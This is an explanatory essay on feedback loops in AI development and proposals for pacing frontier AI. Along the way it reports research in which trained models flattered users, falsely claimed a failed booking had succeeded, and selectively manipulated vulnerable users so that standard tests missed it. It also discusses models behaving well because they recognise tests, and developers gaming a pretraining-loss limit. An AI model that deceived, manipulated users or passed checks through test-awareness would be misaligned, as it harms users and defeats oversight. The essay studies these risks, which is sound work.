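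OpenAI writes only that each of the changes "may have played a part", though people often cite the incident as proof that training on user approval makes models flatter users. The company does not report the obvious test, which would have been to leave out the users' ratings and keep everything else. Still, it thinks that users' ratings probably amplified the problem, and it had little reason to invent this.

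The incident is evidence that people's reactions can change a model, but not that models change people's reactions in turn, which would complete the loop. People liked flattery long before there were chatbots, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that earlier versions of ChatGPT had made them like it more. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company corrected the fault within days because it was conspicuous. If each update had been only slightly more flattering than the last, users and staff might have got used to the flattery.

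### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how much training on user feedback could change a model's behavior if nobody intervened. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the ratings and gave the new version to the simulated users, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising.

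The model soon learned to behave harmfully to get good ratings. When a booking tool failed, it told users that it had booked their trip. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion weights, also became more harmful.

Most real users would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the simulated users reward it, and gave those users profiles that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were of this kind, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It learned to do this even when the profiles did not suggest that the users were gullible.

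Ordinary tests can easily miss a fault like this. If a model misbehaves with 2% of users, a tester who tries it with 30 randomly chosen user profiles has a 55% chance of missing it. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

The remedies the researchers tried only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data barely reduced the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies in the booking task. But the trained model then learned to talk users out of their trips, which avoided any need to tell them that the tool had failed.

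The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would do so. The users' tastes also stayed fixed, so the experiment tests only how users' reactions change a model. It doesn't test whether the model changes what users want, a possibility that Carroll's formal models cover. Training on feedback from paid raters should carry less risk of targeting, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer.

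### What real users rate highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers studied how real users rate conversations that might weaken their judgement. Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In a severe case, the chatbot might confirm a user's belief that family members and spies are stalking them, or a user might let the chatbot make one decision after another. On a check set, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale.

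| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| Severely vulnerable user | about 1 in 300 |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day of the kind in the first row. Risk was concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Actual harm is probably undercounted, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

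The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, got a thumbs-up more often than average. Those in which users had acted against their own values got much worse ratings than average. This is unsurprising, because the classifier identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret. Still, the pattern suggests that users rate harmful conversations poorly when they notice the harm but rate some of them well when they don't. The ratings cannot show whether users would have preferred a more careful answer, because users had no such answer to compare.

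Whether this affects later models depends on what the developer does with the ratings. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 invented prompts designed to bring out answers that weaken users' judgement. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest did not much change how common such answers were. So this reward model would neither strengthen the loop much nor correct the fault.

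Risky conversations became more common among the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A user loop could produce this trend, but so could other changes. Users may have become more willing to talk about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. Ratings about simple mistakes may also have become rarer as models made fewer of them, leaving risky conversations as a larger share of the total. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether the same people became more dependent.

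They did find that most conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorting reality got worse as they went on, because users asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations went on more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This is only a correlation, and people who are fond of a chatbot would probably talk to it longer anyway. But a developer who treated long conversations as a sign of quality would still reward models for romantic messages.

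### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to study the complete loop. Suppose a man believes that a local bridge opened in 1931 and mentions this to a chatbot. Its developer trains the next version on such conversations, and that version tells him the same date. He takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more certain, although the chatbot has only repeated his belief. If this happens to many people, a population could become confident of something false.

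In their mathematical model, everyone tries to estimate the same number from their own noisy measurements and from an AI system that learns from all of them. The group locks in to a false value if

(*N* − 1) × *λ*<sub>1</sub> × *λ*<sub>2</sub> > 1

where *N* − 1 is the number of people, *λ*<sub>1</sub> is the weight that the AI system gives to each person's belief and *λ*<sub>2</sub> is the weight that each person gives to the AI system's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The left-hand side is a loop gain, the amount of borrowed confidence that comes back after one round. With 100 people, it exceeds 1 as soon as both weights are above 0.1.

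How easily that condition is met depends on how the AI system combines what people tell it. If the system adds up everyone's confidence, the gain rises with every new user, so the bar seems low. If it averages, giving each of 100 people a weight of 1/100, the gain is *λ*<sub>2</sub>, and false beliefs lock in only if people trust the AI system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups get larger. They leave out fact-checking and other outside sources of knowledge, which would pull the group back towards the truth.

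The researchers then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. Another copy played an authority that read all the opinions and summarised them for everyone. On all four topics, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations, the group ended up close to one extreme. However, the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts during the simulation. Because the same model played every part, the copies may also have agreed more readily than 100 different people would.

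The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a free website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the variety of those about morality, politics and religion. If new versions learn people's ideas and repeat them back, variety should start to fall faster when the site switches to a new version. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5.

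A change in who was using the site could have caused the downturns, so the researchers followed individuals among the most active 1% of users and controlled for language, conversation length and time. After a switch, variety was lower on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not one of them (*p* = 0.07). The measures overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate studies would be.

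There are other possible explanations for the drops. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so users bring it more of those and fewer others. Users may also divide their work differently between an expensive model and a cheap one. GPT-4 was also missing from the data for about four months, and the researchers could allow for this only roughly. They call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

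These drops suggest that new versions influence users. Even if measured perfectly, they would be much weaker evidence that users had influenced those versions, because a new version trained on no recent human text could still narrow what people write about.

### Following the same people from model to model

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) also follows individuals through a change of model, comparing how 246 users phrased their messages before and after they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By the end of their time with GPT-3.5, users had settled into fixed habits. After the switch, their phrasing varied about as much as a typical new user's. A new model can loosen some habits that people formed with an old one, which might weaken the user loop at each release. This is consistent with the lock-in study, because people can vary their phrasing more while writing about fewer ideas.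 Both studies use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and neither measured users' beliefs.

*Tailored to you* (2026) followed the same participants over repeated sessions with a chatbot. They came to see it as more competent, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compared reviews of the companion service Character.AI across versions of its app, but did not track individual users.

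To measure the loop itself, researchers would have to record the same people's opinions before and after several releases and know how those people's feedback had affected each new model. Outsiders could do some of this. Qiu and colleagues suggest measuring a chatbot's influence on users with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers. But only the developer can train the next model both with and without users' feedback and compare the two versions.

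## How to tell a loop from other causes

Two quantities that drift in one direction for decades will usually correlate strongly, even if neither affects the other. For example, the death rate in England and Wales and the share of weddings held in the Church of England both fell between 1866 and 1911. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule calculated the correlation between them as 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Most quantities in AI development have drifted upwards for years, so they can correlate strongly for the same reason.

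For example, Claude wrote a growing share of Anthropic's code in 2025 and 2026 while Anthropic's models improved faster. A research loop would produce this pattern, but so would a common cause. If the company hired several hundred good engineers, they might use more AI and also build better models. Causation could also run in only one direction. Better models write more code, but that code does little for the next model if most of it goes into billing and dashboards.

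A loop can also exist without showing up in the data if its effects take longer to appear than the period studied. Suppose flattering chatbots make people want more flattery, but tastes take three years to change. Two years of user ratings would then show no sign of the loop, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that there wasn't one.

### What faster progress establishes

By METR's central estimates, Anthropic's progress rose to 1.9 times its old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, so AI added 0.72 times the old rate and everything else added 0.18. Both inputs are uncertain. If the new rate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one and AI's share of the increase anywhere from 50% to 90%, AI could have added anywhere from 0.05 to 1.71 times the old rate.

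Even if 0.72 were exact, it would show only that AI help leads to faster progress. For there to be a loop, faster progress must also lead to more AI help.

The acceleration can sustain itself only if, as capability rises, AI's help with research grows faster than the problems get harder. Suppose that software efficiency doubles over the next year and that the remaining problems take twice as much research effort for the same percentage gain. From the same starting value of 0.72, the rate of progress rises from 1.9 to 2.4 if better AI multiplies research effort by 2.5, but falls to 1.4 if it multiplies effort by 1.5.

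To choose between them, a company would have to measure how much models help at several levels of capability, perhaps by giving similar teams models from different months. It would also need to know how fast problems get harder, which it could estimate from how much a team slows down when its tools stay the same.

### Two loops that fit the same record

In the table, each cycle of a hypothetical research loop takes half a year. Outside causes such as hiring add a fixed amount to the old rate of progress, 0.37 in the first column and 0.25 in the second. The loop then adds the gain multiplied by the previous half-year's excess over the old rate.

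| Half-year | Rate of progress, gain 0.8 | Rate of progress, gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 7.4 |

The two loops differ by at most about 0.12 over the first 18 months, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. AI's share of the excess in the third half-year, 59% with the weaker loop and 73% with the stronger one, doesn't separate them well either. Yet the weaker loop levels off below 2.9, while the stronger one accelerates for as long as its gain lasts.

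A longer record would distinguish a weak loop from a strong one, but only because the outside causes stay constant. If hiring kept speeding up, a weak loop could look like a strong one for years.

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss has the same problem. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. One good discovery could produce a sudden bend like this, while a strengthening loop should produce a curve that steepens gradually. A dozen or so models are too few to distinguish the two shapes with much confidence.

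The bend might also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is worried about it. One possible cause is that OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models have trained more heavily on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured 19 open models on code, web text and other material and found that the choice of text made little difference to how perplexity related to capability. That makes the code explanation less likely, though OpenAI's models could differ.

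### Study designs

The most direct way to measure AI help is to withhold it at random. If a company makes half its research teams wait a month for a new model that raises output by 10%, it loses 5% of a month's research. The main weakness is that teams affect one another. Teams with the new model may improve code that everyone uses, which hides part of the benefit. They may also take more than their share of the chips, which exaggerates the benefit.

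Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer faced this problem in a trial of deworming drugs in Kenya, published in 2004. Treated children infect fewer of their classmates, so comparing treated and untreated children in the same school would miss part of the benefit. They instead phased in the drugs by school, across 75 schools, and found that absence fell by about a quarter. An AI company could likewise randomise departments instead of single tasks, but it has few departments, and nobody can randomise the handful of companies at the frontier.

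Outages and gradual roll-outs are natural experiments, in which something other than the researcher determines who has access. Studying them requires little beyond good record-keeping. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, more people had begun using tools to bypass such blocks. The two-day drop measures the disruption from suddenly losing a tool, but such a short interruption would hardly affect a loop that takes months.

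Studies of staggered access, in which some people get a tool before others, last longer. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gradually gave an AI assistant to about 5,000 customer support agents, and found that the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 14%. The weakness of such studies is that managers may give a tool to the keenest teams first, and those teams might have improved more than the others anyway.

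A developer could follow an effect all the way round a loop by training two lines of models and cutting one link of the loop in one line. For the research loop, one group would use each new model to build the next, while the other would use the first model to build every later one. The difference between the lines after several generations would be the loop's contribution. This roughly doubles the cost of training. Using models a hundredth of the size would cost far less, but a loop with small models may have a different gain from one with large models.

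Ecologists have used the same idea to study snowshoe hares in northern Canada, whose numbers rise and crash about every ten years, followed by those of the lynx that eat them. Records of the two animals can't show how much of the cycle comes from predators and how much from food. Charles Krebs and colleagues therefore fenced predators out of some areas of Yukon forest, fed the hares in others, and did both in another. They reported in 1995 that keeping predators out doubled the density of hares, extra food tripled it, and the two together raised it 11-fold, compared with the sixfold increase expected if the effects were independent.

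Experiments that cut one link at a time can miss such combinations. The fence also let in birds of prey, and a filter meant to remove AI-written text from training data would likewise miss some of it.

Another test is to fit a model to the early years and check whether it predicts the later ones. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff did this with the leading models of exchange rates. The models forecast no better than assuming that rates would not change, even when given the true later values of their inputs. A straight line through OpenAI's losses up to 2025 would also have failed to predict its losses in 2026.

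This test needs little computing, but it can take years, and a model can pass it for the wrong reason. For example, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.76, and log-perplexity would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new rate or nearly three years at the old one. The date it gets there will show whether the fast trend lasted, but not whether a loop caused it, since a run of human discoveries could also sustain the trend.

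Sensitivity analysis, which varies a model's assumptions to see which results still hold, takes the least work of these methods. Ross Levine and David Renelt applied it in 1992 to published explanations of why some countries grow faster than others. Nearly all of the relationships failed to hold under some reasonable choice of other variables. The relationship between growth and investment did hold, but that could be because investment causes growth or because growing countries have more to invest. Sensitivity analysis also can't test what a model leaves out, so rerunning a growth model that has no competition loop can't show whether competition affects growth.

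### When the measurement changes what happens

Studies of AI progress can affect that progress, because AI companies read them. A forecast of rapid progress could speed progress up by attracting investors, or slow it down by alarming a government. This is another case of performative prediction, and it complicates the test on later years. If a forecast leads to a rule that slows research, the forecast will look wrong even if it was right about the loop.

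Forecasters can partly avoid this by stating what they expect under current policy and what they expect under particular new rules. They could also give a sealed forecast to an outside evaluator, who would publish it after the date it covers.

Publishing a measurement also has side effects. Pachocki (2026) admits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that OpenAI's record gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position. Twelve days later, Anthropic released its own record in reply. Each company now knows more about how hard it must work to compete, and outsiders know more about both.

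The effect is stronger when a measurement becomes a rule. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once a government uses it for control.

### A limit on how well models predict text

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the record as part of a proposal for slowing AI development. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. Such a limit would add a balancing link to the research loop, because progress in pretraining would have to wait for progress in monitoring.

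OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say in their post where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Pretraining loss is a useful gauge of capability because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, reaches a ceiling more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. Training compute, the usual alternative, is becoming a poor one. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the threshold for a frontier model under California and New York law. These details come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute.

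Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning. The table gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability |
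|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable.

Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the measure. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, or use a different training objective, so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as good. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To make a model look worse on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

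Suppose, for example, that a company trains its model to put 10% of its probability on a nonsense symbol, and later undoes this. Until then, every correct prediction gets 0.9 times its proper probability, which raises the loss by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. If OpenAI's scores use natural logarithms per token, that would hide about eight months of progress at the 2026 rate. An inspector who saw the model's predictions would notice this crude trick at once, but might miss subtler ones.

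Some mismatch would remain even if nobody cheated. Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that it does not always favour the more accurate model. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761 on OpenAI's measure and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 0.237 on Anthropic's, but we can't tell from these scores which model is better. A common limit would require developers to use the same test.

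Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit would redirect research. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller base models, where any flaw in a reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic's evidence is a comparison of four models that went through later training at the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest.

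This comparison is also only a correlation. Fable 5.2 was the model most aware of being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved better, as Kaplan acknowledges. A better test would build two equally capable models, one from a strong base with light reinforcement learning and one from a weak base with heavy reinforcement learning, and compare their behavior when they don't suspect a test. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger bases can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this is a real drawback but expects the models used for monitoring to get stronger too.

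Ivanov's regression gives a rough estimate of how much a limit could slow progress. Among the open models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, while the open frontier rose by 13.3. On these figures, a limit would slow progress to about 52% of the observed rate (confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a limit could cause and isn't sure that it applies to closed models.

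It is probably an upper bound because, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976, people change their behaviour when a policy changes, so a relationship from before the change may not hold afterwards. The developers in Ivanov's data were free to improve pretraining. If a limit led them to move staff and chips into reinforcement learning, and the move raised the 6.9 points by half, progress would continue at 78% of its old speed.

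Of Kaplan's objections, the redirection of research seems the hardest to answer, because it applies even to companies that follow the rule honestly. Inspectors might catch gaming, but they can't stop a company from working on whatever the rule leaves out. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants more attention to how much of model development AI does. Measuring this would track the research loop itself, but estimating the speed-up from it would require trials like those described above.

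### A wait between generations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed lengthening the loop's delay. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists speed limits on AI that improves AI among five principles for new laws. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

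A longer delay barely changes the loop gain, so it affects how quickly improvements build up but not how far they eventually go. At a gain of 1.2, it takes between 12 and 13 trips around the loop for the improvement per trip to become ten times as large as the first. That takes about 4.1 years if each trip lasts 120 days, and 6.7 years if a 75-day wait extends each trip to 195 days.

In practice the wait would slow research by much less, because researchers would keep using the previous model. Suppose progress runs at 1.7 times the old rate with the previous model and 1.9 times with the new one. A 75-day wait would then set research back by only about eight days. If the rates were 4 and 8, it would set research back by about 37 days. The wait therefore matters more when the loop is stronger, that is, when each generation adds more help.

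A legally required wait would matter most if AI systems could build their successors very quickly. A loop that took ten days could repeat 36 times a year, but with a wait of 60 to 90 days in each cycle, it could repeat only four or five times. A company might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, each too minor to count as "significantly more capable", so the law would have to compare each model with the last one that went through a full wait.

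The exemption for safety work is probably as valuable as the delay itself. Safety researchers would have the best model two or three months before capability researchers, which would give the safety-research loop a head start in every generation. If investigating a fault takes six months, the delay covers a third to a half of that time. But time alone won't expose a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them, since it can keep passing them throughout the delay.

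The wait would also affect the competition loop. Parekh notes Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If one company waited alone, it could lose much of its lead when each model helps a lot with AI development. A law that required every American company to wait would remove that problem among American companies, but they could still lose their lead over China.

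Inspectors would need to see what a company's chips were doing during the wait. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job with details such as its user, model and data. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Companies would also be tempted to describe capability research as safety research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capability research than exempt work that speeds up AI progress.

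Anthropic could also use its 14-day wait as a natural experiment, because safety teams can use each new model immediately and capability teams get it two weeks later. If output rises in the safety teams on the first day and in the capability teams on the fifteenth, the two rises give separate estimates of how much the model helps. Two weeks is a short time to measure research output, and the teams do different work. But the experiment repeats with every new model, so after several generations Anthropic would have some evidence on whether more capable models help more.
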